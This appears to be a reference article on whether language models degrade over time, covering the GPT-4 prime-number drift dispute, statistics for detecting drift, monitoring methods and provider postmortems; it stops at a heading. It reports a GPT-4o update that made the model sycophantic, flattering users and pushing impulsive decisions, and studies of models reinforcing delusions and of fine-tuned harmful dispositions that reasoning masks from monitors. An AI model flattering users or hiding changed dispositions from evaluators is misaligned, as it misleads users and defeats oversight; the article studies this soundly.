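# Behavior drift or capability decline: the "Is GPT-4 getting worse?" debate and how to judge such claims

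## The 2023 study of GPT-4 and the dispute over its prime-number test

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by May some users were complaining that it had become worse. In July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, published measurements that seemed to support these complaints. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), reported that GPT-4's score on a prime-number test had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil). They agreed that the model's answers had changed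 but saw no evidence in the data that it could do less than before.

### Capability, behavior and snapshots

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first, pre-training, fits the model to large amounts of text and takes months for the largest models. The resulting model can continue a text but does not hold a conversation. The second stage, fine-tuning, is shorter and much cheaper, and it trains the model to chat and to avoid outputs the company does not want. Companies fine-tune a model regularly but never repeat its pre-training.

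Narayanan and Kapoor's reply distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it can do under some suitable prompt or setting, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to particular prompts under particular settings. A model that can do long division may still answer a division problem by guessing, and getting it to display the ability, for instance by rewording the prompt, is called elicitation. Behavior drift is a change over time in the outputs a service gives to the same prompts, while capability decline is a loss of ability that better prompting or other settings do not restore. Because they took capabilities to come from pre-training, they expected plenty of drift and little decline.

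A language model changes only when its developer changes it. OpenAI gives programmers access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts and receive answers. It offers snapshots there, which are dated versions of a model with fixed names. In 2023 OpenAI kept each snapshot available for only a few months, but that was long enough for the researchers to ask an old version and a new one the same questions.

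### What the study measured

Chen and colleagues compared the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor GPT-3.5. All four received identical prompts. The researchers left the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) at its default and set the temperature, which governs how much chance enters into the choice of words, to a low 0.1. The version that circulated in July had four tasks. The final version, of 31 October 2023, has eight:

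- deciding whether a number is prime (1,000 questions);
- counting the "happy numbers" in an interval, a puzzle about repeatedly squaring and adding digits (500 questions);
- responding to sensitive or dangerous questions (100 questions);
- answering 1,506 questions from public opinion polls;
- answering questions that require several Wikipedia passages, through an agent built with the software framework LangChain;
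- writing code for 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode;
- answering questions from the US medical licensing exam;
- solving 467 visual puzzles, which the models received as grids of numbers.

The study later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, as Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, noted.

Scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. The June version of GPT-4 counted happy numbers less accurately, produced less code that ran without edits, and answered fewer of the sensitive and opinion questions. Its score on the medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but it gained about two points on the visual puzzles and rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on the Wikipedia questions. GPT-3.5 improved on both mathematical tasks.

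The jump on the Wikipedia questions is a reason to be cautious about treating any of these scores as a measure of ability. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 correctly worked out that two politicians were both Democrats but did not put its answer in the format LangChain required, so the software returned an error and the answer counted as wrong. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers differed between the March and June versions, about three times the change in accuracy, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

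### Five hundred primes

Each question in the prime-number test asked whether a number, such as 17077, was prime, and instructed the model to think step by step before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. The method taught in school for checking whether a number is prime is to divide it by every prime up to its square root. If none divides it evenly, the number is prime. For 17077, this takes 31 divisions.

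In the July version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 488 of them right, and the June version got 12. GPT-3.5's score rose from 37 to 434 over the same period.

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the right answer for every number on this list was "yes", so the score measured only how often a model said "yes". A one-line program that prints "[Yes]" would get 100%. They then tested the same four snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. March GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and June GPT-4 almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. The AI as Normal Technology article described all four models as "equally awful", since each was guessing and usually gave the same answer whatever the number.

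A response bias is a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor speculated that fine-tuning after March may have switched GPT-4's bias from "yes" to "no" by exposing it to fewer primes and more composites. Only OpenAI could confirm this.

The final version of Chen and colleagues' paper includes its own 500 composites alongside the 500 primes. On this balanced list, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The paper also includes confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong answer separately. The results for GPT-4 are as follows.

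| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | Overall accuracy | Share of all answers that were "prime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 1.3% |

With equal numbers of primes and composites, overall accuracy is the average of the first two columns, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. June GPT-4 scored barely higher. Comparing how often a model answers "prime" for primes and for composites separates skill from bias. March GPT-4 answered "prime" for 97.6% of primes and 29.6% of composites, a gap of 68 points. June GPT-4 did so for 2.4% of primes and 0.2% of composites, a gap of about 2 points. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero.

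Chen and colleagues accepted that June GPT-4 had a strong bias towards "composite", and cited Narayanan and Kapoor for similar findings. (They put the share of "composite" answers at 99.7%, but the two figures they add, 49.9 and 48.8, make 98.7.) However, their numbers do not fit the critics' claim that March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", because it got 70.4% of composites right.

### Two kinds of composite number

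The two sides chose very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used composites between 1,000 and 20,000 that were products of two primes, both above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled uniformly from all the composites in the same range.

By this reference's own count, there are 16,907 composites from 1,000 to 20,000. Of these, 9,501 (56.2%) are even, 11,401 (67.4%) are even or end in 5, and 16,001 (94.6%) have a prime factor under 30. The critics drew all 500 of their numbers from the remaining 906. A uniform sample of 500 composites would contain about 27 of those.

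So it is quite possible that March GPT-4 called nearly all of the critics' composites prime and most of the study's composites composite. But the count also makes the 84.0% somewhat less impressive. A solver that looked only at the last digit, answering "composite" if the number was even or ended in 5 and "prime" otherwise, would get every prime right and about 67.4% of the composites, for an overall accuracy of 83.7%. A solver that also knew the digit-sum test for divisibility by 3 would get about 82% of the composites, well above March GPT-4's 70.4%.

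The near-match with the last-digit rule does not prove that March GPT-4 followed it, because the totals do not show which composites the model got right. It may have missed some easy ones and caught some hard ones. But if it caught every composite that can be recognized by its last digit, it caught only about 15 of the remaining 163 or so, which would be close to what Narayanan and Kapoor described.

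June GPT-4 did not show even the last-digit skill, since it answered "composite" to nearly everything. This was probably because it had stopped writing out steps, although the prompt asked for them, and not because it could no longer tell even numbers from odd ones. Its average answer fell from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Chen and colleagues also ran the test without asking for steps. March GPT-4 then scored 59.6%, so the written steps had added 24.4 points. June GPT-4 scored 51.0%, practically the same as when it was asked for steps.

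Part of GPT-3.5's improvement between March and June came from a change in the order of its reasoning and answer. In March it tended to write "[No]" first and reason afterwards. Sometimes it then correctly concluded that the number was prime, but the answer still counted as wrong. By June it reasoned first and answered last.

Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the terse answers from the June version of GPT-4. They thought the terseness made little difference, because in their view the models were not doing the divisions even when they wrote out the steps.

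### The transcript about 19997

Narayanan and Kapoor used March GPT-4's answer about 19997, which is prime, as their example. The model noted that the number is odd, put its square root at about 141.4, listed every prime from 3 to 139, and stated that none of them divides 19997, but it showed no division. They called this pretending because the model started the method and then skipped to the end. In a Twitter post that VentureBeat quoted, Narayanan wrote that the researchers "mistook mimicry for reasoning".

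Chen and colleagues printed the same transcript in their final version as an example of correct reasoning steps. They added a second answer to the same question, in which March GPT-4 wrote out a quotient for each of the 33 primes. This comes close to what the critics Narayanan and Kapoor had said would be clear evidence of reasoning, a remainder for every candidate divisor. They had placed a bare "not a factor" for each in a gray area. Some of the quotients are wrong (the model gave 869.87 for 19997 ÷ 23 instead of 869.43), but none of those errors affects the verdict.

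The authors also picked eight numbers at random and read March GPT-4's steps for each. They judged the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors, and the conclusion correct in seven of the eight cases.

The result is less reassuring given which eight numbers were tested. Five are primes, which none of the candidate divisors divide, so a model that merely asserts this gets the same correct answer as one that checks. The model did write out divisions for three of the five. Of the three composites, 16450 is even and 9175 ends in 5. Only 4323 required the model to find a divisor that the last digit does not reveal, and there it failed. It said 4323 was not divisible by 3, giving the quotient as 1441 with a remainder, although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. Chen and colleagues point out this error. The transcript contains a second error of the same kind, where the model said 4323 was not divisible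 by 11 and gave the quotient as 393 with a remainder, although 11 × 393 is also exactly 4323.

"Pretending" therefore seems too strong a description of every answer from March GPT-4, since some contain real quotients. But there is little evidence that the quotients determined the final answer, and the transcript about 4323 is evidence that they didn't.

### How people took the study

Many readers already had a theory about why GPT-4 might be getting worse. Users had been complaining on OpenAI's forum since May, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), and some people suspected the company of running smaller models to cut costs. An alleged leak of GPT-4's design came with a widely viewed claim that OpenAI had lowered quality to save computation. A Twitter user quoted by the German broadcaster DW thought the vague answers were meant to sell subscriptions.

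After Business Insider reported that users were calling GPT-4 "lazier" and "dumber", Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied on Twitter that the company had made the model worse. He wrote that each new version was smarter than the last, and hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

The study came out the following week, and the complainers took it as vindication. In a post that Digital Trends reproduced, one user took it to show that the June version was "objectively worse". Some of the press got the test wrong. *Over just a few months* (Confino, 2023), in Fortune, described the 97.6% as the share of attempts on which GPT-4 had recognized the single number 17077 as prime, but the test used 500 different numbers. Other coverage was more careful. *ChatGPT's performance is declining in some areas* (Matsakis, 2023) included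 Narayanan's observation that the researchers had also found improvements.

The researchers claimed less than the headlines did, although they gave the headlines some basis by writing that performance on some tasks had gotten "substantially worse". Zaharia confirmed that they were not suggesting OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose. In a tweet that VentureBeat quoted, he opened with the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% but summarized the study as showing significant changes in behavior. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. He told Confino that the main message was that such drifts happen, and added that tuning a model for some tasks can hurt it on others. In a 20 July update to a blog post, OpenAI said that most of its metrics had improved, but it too conceded that performance on some tasks might get worse.

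Some people who doubted the decline still thought users had reason to complain about OpenAI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. But Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, also repeated his complaint that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without release notes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly acknowledged that it takes work to find prompts that suit a particular job, and that users whose prompts stop working are not much helped by knowing the capability still exists.

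Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the case on 4 October 2023, in a talk at the launch of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university initiative on language models. They released the annotated slides with a post on AI as Normal Technology, *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*. The slides (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) use the GPT-4 study to illustrate prompt sensitivity, the danger that a result reflects the wording of a prompt and nothing intrinsic to the model. They summarize the study as showing that behavior had changed for certain prompts, and say that slightly different prompts would now elicit the capability. Their earlier article had offered no such prompt for prime numbers. They had changed the numbers instead, and if all four models were equally awful at the task, there was not much capability to elicit.

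## Checking that the outputs changed by more than chance

Chen's team and its critics could compare two snapshots of GPT-4, but someone who complains that a chatbot has become worse usually has no old version to test. There are also simpler explanations to rule out before looking for a change in the model. The same model can answer the same prompt differently by chance, the prompt may have changed, or the user may have come to expect more.

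### What user reports can show

In autumn 2026 the website Android Authority asked its readers whether Google's Gemini had gotten worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that more than 1,200 people voted. Over 60% thought it had gotten worse, just under 20% thought it hadn't, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use Gemini.

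The respondents were readers who chose to answer a question about whether Gemini had gotten worse, on a site that had covered complaints that it was getting "dumber". The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3 points, therefore doesn't apply. The four shares add up to about 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for people who thought Gemini had improved.

The readers' comments show how expectations affect their judgments. One reader last found Gemini competitive in December 2025, and compared it unfavorably with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that the reader used every day at work. The reader could have made the same comment if Gemini had not changed but its rivals had improved. Another reader estimated that the answers had become less comprehensive by a factor of about five. That claim is about outputs, so anyone who had saved some old answers could check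 it.

Complaints about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, began within days of its release in September 2026. According to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, users in China suspected OpenAI of sending their questions to weaker models. 快科技 blamed a shortage of computing power but gave no evidence. Some users felt that an app update had helped. 快科技 also observed that such complaints appear a few days after every new release. If so, they are weak evidence about any particular model, since they would have appeared whether or not it had changed.

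User reports are still useful because people try far more kinds of task than any test includes, and companies have traced some complaints to real faults in their services. CFO Dive reported that when users called GPT-4 "lazy" in late 2023, OpenAI said a change might affect only some prompts and so be hard to detect. A fixed set of test questions can easily miss a change like that. Complaints are most useful when they include the exact prompt, the settings and the old answer, so that someone else can rerun the prompt.

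### Comparing a model with itself

Rerunning a prompt once is not enough to show that a model has changed, because the same model can give different answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A null test measures how much this variation affects the outputs by comparing two sets from the same unchanged model.

Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 with their 1,506 opinion-poll questions. When they asked each snapshot every question twice, the March snapshot's answers differed on 2.8% of the questions and the June snapshot's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed. That is almost four times the rate within the noisier snapshot, so chance cannot explain the change. Refusals cannot explain it either, because GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months.

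The 2.8% and 7.0% apply only to that model, those questions and the low temperature of 0.1. At a higher temperature, repeated runs of the same snapshot would give different answers more often.

Test scores need a similar check. Suppose a model scored 84% last month and 81% today. How many questions does it take to tell a drop of 3 points from luck? Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real drop of this size four times out of five, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the corresponding rule: the drop must be at least 2.8 standard errors. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference.)

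If each run uses its own *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √((0.84 × 0.16 + 0.81 × 0.19)/*n*), or √(0.2883/*n*). Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.03 gives *n* ≈ 2,511, so each run needs about 2,500 questions. With 100 questions per run, the score would have to fall from 84% to about 67% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

The test needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones and we compare the results question by question, because questions that both get right or both get wrong then add no noise. Suppose 6.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The net loss is still 3 points, but the 0.2883 in the formula becomes 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.0991, and about 860 questions are enough. If 4% went one way and 1% the other, about 430 would be enough.

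GPT-4's fall from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 prime and composite numbers was certainly not luck, since it is about 17 standard errors. Its gain of about two points on 467 visual puzzles may be chance, because two independent runs of that length can reliably detect only a change of about 8 points or more. Comparing the runs puzzle by puzzle would lower this threshold to about 4 points if a tenth of the results flipped.

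### The "winter break" test

Users complained that GPT-4 was giving simplified answers or telling them to do the work themselves, but OpenAI said in December 2023 that it had not updated the model since 11 November. The prompt could still have changed, because a system prompt can include the current date. Some people suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

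Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. In a post that Willison reproduced, Lynch said he ran one coding prompt with two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December, and collected 477 answers for each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date made no difference, a gap this large should appear less than once in four million tries.

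Lynch's result did not hold up. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported that he ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. Other users also had trouble reproducing the result, according to CFO Dive. These failed reproductions are stronger evidence against it than the bell-curve objection. That objection is probably not the whole explanation, because an average of 477 lengths tends to follow a bell curve even when the individual lengths don't.

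Even a real effect of this size would not have explained the complaints. The gap was 5%, and the p-value implies that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, three times the gap, so no user could have noticed it from a few answers. All 954 answers also came from one coding prompt. They could show a good deal about that prompt, but for a claim about the model the sample size is one, because what matters is the number of different questions.

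Lynch's post doesn't mention a null test, such as a comparison of two batches of May answers. Without one, it is hard to know whether the batches differed because of their dates or because of something else, such as the servers that handled them. Zaharia told CFO Dive that the training text from December might be less detailed, but the difference was small and could well be due to chance.

### Monitoring a service over time

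Monitoring that starts before anyone complains provides the missing "before" measurement. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. From 5 March 2023, the team sent the same 1,000 questions, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day. OpenAI could point that name to a new version at any time. After 207 days, the researchers compared successive periods by the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in reference answers.

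| Period in 2023 | Average word overlap | Change from previous period, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March – 23 March | 0.2816 | – |
| 24 March – 9 May | 0.2965 | 17.0 |
| 10 May – 27 June | 0.2960 | −1.0 |
| 28 June – 14 August | 0.2457 | −142.0 |
| 15 August – 2 October | 0.2457 | 0.2 |

The outputs changed abruptly twice, with almost no change in between. The small values of −1.0 and 0.2 come from splitting each stable stretch in half, so they are effectively null tests. This pattern fits a provider switching versions on particular days and is hard to explain by gradual decline.

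Word overlap measures quality poorly because a good answer may use different words. Tu and colleagues also scored 20 standard tasks every month. Most scores changed little, but reading comprehension on the SQuAD test fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 78.0% in June to 73.4% in July. Both falls coincide with the abrupt changes in the daily record.

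Asking thousands of questions every day is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. With each token (a word or piece of a word), some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates, which carry far more information than the token itself. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and average the log-probabilities over a batch of such requests. To judge whether two batches differ, they pool them, split the pool at random many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original one.

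At GPT-4.1's prices, testing one model every hour for a year costs $0.14 this way, $146 by comparing longer answers to 25 prompts, and $332 by asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The researchers tried all three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The cheapest method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its overall lead over the algebra questions was small enough to be chance, so its clearer advantages are its price and its sensitivity to small changes.

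Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, even though the parameter files that anyone can download for these models do not change. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. Still, OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation.

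No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a change it detects may make no difference to a user. It works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, which made up 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

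Both of these monitors use APIs, while most people who complain about a chatbot use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared API and app responses from ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Each scenario was run on both models through both the API and the app, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for helpful behaviors, such as pushing back, and harmful ones, such as reinforcing the delusion. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. An API test can therefore miss what app users see, even when OpenAI's documentation presents the API version as a way to evaluate the chat model.

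Kirgis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in mid-August and early October 2025, both times under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. The balance between helpful and harmful behavior reversed. ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same over those months, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The size of the shift is less certain because the test had only 14 scenarios and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the combined scores).

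### When a changed model gives the same answers

Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford University, objected that studies like ChatLog and the one by Kirgis and colleagues do not state how small a change they could detect. Without that information, a result of "no change" is weak evidence that the model stayed the same. Kaplan proposed calibrating a drift test like a laboratory scale, by first checking that it shows no change when nothing has changed and then testing it on changes of known size.

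The main test has 30 questions about self-interest, for example whether the model would decline access or resources that its task does not need. Each question comes in six wordings, and another model classifies the answers. For the null test, Kaplan asked every question twice for each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two rounds differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, with a typical spread of about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

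For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that contained subtly harmful advice. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice tends to make a model behave worse on unrelated questions too. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of acceptable answers, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

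| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% model looked unchanged. Kaplan could say that any shift was probably smaller than 3 points, which is more informative than "no change found". This bound leaves out differences between servers, which moved an unmodified model's scores by up to about 3 points. But with reasoning off, the 75% model gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. Measurements of its internal activity had also moved about 70% of the way to those of the model trained only on harmful advice.

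A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run, the 75% model's score dropped by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it, but found signs of this in under 2% of replies. Reasoning may have reduced the drop because the fine-tuning examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning also pushed all the models' scores towards the maximum, which left less room for differences, but that could explain only part of a 30-point gap.

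Kaplan's experiment used deliberately bad training data and measured the model's inclinations, not its skill at a task. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models. But the experiment shows that a model can change even when its answers stay the same. A monitor that only tests the model with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when an operator shortens the reasoning or turns it off to save money.

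## Finding which part of the service changed

Even when a test shows that a service's outputs changed, the cause may lie outside the model. After three incidents in 2025 and 2026, the companies published what had gone wrong, and the causes were very different.

### The parts behind a model name

A user who selects "GPT-4o" or "Claude Sonnet 4" is using a service made of several parts that the provider can change separately. The model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. The provider runs them with serving software on particular hardware, and a routing system decides which server gets each request. Filters check for misuse. A system prompt gives the model instructions, an effort setting governs how much it reasons before it answers, and other code decides how much of the earlier conversation it sees. In a programming tool such as Claude Code, much of this belongs to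 the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, manages its context and runs its tools. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that providers often update these parts without changing the public name.

Filters and routing can change which model answers. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request as risky, it sometimes passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in Fable 5's scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, a separate log recorded the switch, so a tester who read only the responses would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

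An outsider can narrow down the cause by varying one part and holding the others as steady as possible.

| Comparison | What a difference points to | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| API against app | Harness, system prompt or app settings | The two may always have differed |
| Dated snapshot against moving name | New weights | A server fault can affect both |
| One provider against another | Serving software, hardware or routing | Providers may use different settings |
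| High effort against the default | Effort setting | The model may still skip reasoning on some turns |
| New session against a resumed one | Context handling | Long sessions are harder anyway |
| System prompt with and without one line | That line | Lines can have effects in combination |

Kirgis and colleagues found large gaps between ChatGPT's app and its API, but a difference today does not show that anything got worse. To blame the app for a decline, one would also need to know that the gap used to be smaller.

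### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the high-scoring kinds become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI described no experiment that removed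 them one at a time.

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had mentioned a change in the system prompt as the possible cause. OpenAI did edit the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, but it did so as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt could reduce the sycophancy even though the fault lay in the weights, so fixing a problem by changing one part of a service doesn't prove that part caused it.

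OpenAI's tests before the launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. This was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because the same kind of approval had probably helped cause it. OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle. The model was still called GPT-4o, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

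### Three server faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 users of Claude began to report worse answers, and Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the infrastructure that serves its models.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, put the initial share at about 0.8%. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change misdirected many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

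On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Before choosing a token, the serving software collects the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. In certain configurations, the compiled method returned the wrong candidates and could leave out the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the root cause. Claude Haiku 3.5 then gave worse answers for almost two weeks. Unrelated details,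 such as which operations ran before it, affected whether the bug appeared, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

Comparing the API with the apps would have revealed little, since Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists both as affected. Comparing providers would have been more useful. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs affected neither platform.

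An average score can hide a routing fault. Suppose misrouted requests scored 20 points lower on some test. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score would fall by 0.16 points, and detecting that reliably from a starting score of 84% would take more than 800,000 questions per run. Even with 16% misrouted, the fall would be only 3.2 points. Some users fared much worse than the average because the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

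Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said that its privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two bugs, but it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It published the full list of three bugs on 17 September.

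### Three changes to Claude Code

The next wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, was about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the harness and reported that the API was unaffected.

| Active in 2026 | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
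| 26 March – 10 April | Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 April – 20 April | Length limit in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good tradeoff. A dialog told users about the change, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later called the tradeoff a mistake.

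The deletion bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. A cache of recently processed text makes each new turn cheaper, but the text leaves the cache after an hour of inactivity. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once at that point, so that there would be less text to reprocess. Instead, the code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the cache useless, and Anthropic thought this was why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

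This bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code themselves. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

Under the length limit, the model was to write at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that size on one test among many could be chance, though its appearance in both models makes that less likely. The limit lasted only four days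 and cannot explain the complaints from March.

If Anthropic is right, a developer who had saved earlier API results could have rerun the same requests and found no decline, which would have suggested that the harness was responsible. BridgeMind AI ran a popular but less careful test in April and announced that hallucinations by Opus 4.6 had risen by 98%. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that critics found the two runs had used different sets of tasks. Results on the tasks common to both runs had barely changed.

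However, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so if an up-to-date copy of Claude Code still performed badly that week, something else must have been the cause.

### Laurenzo's audit

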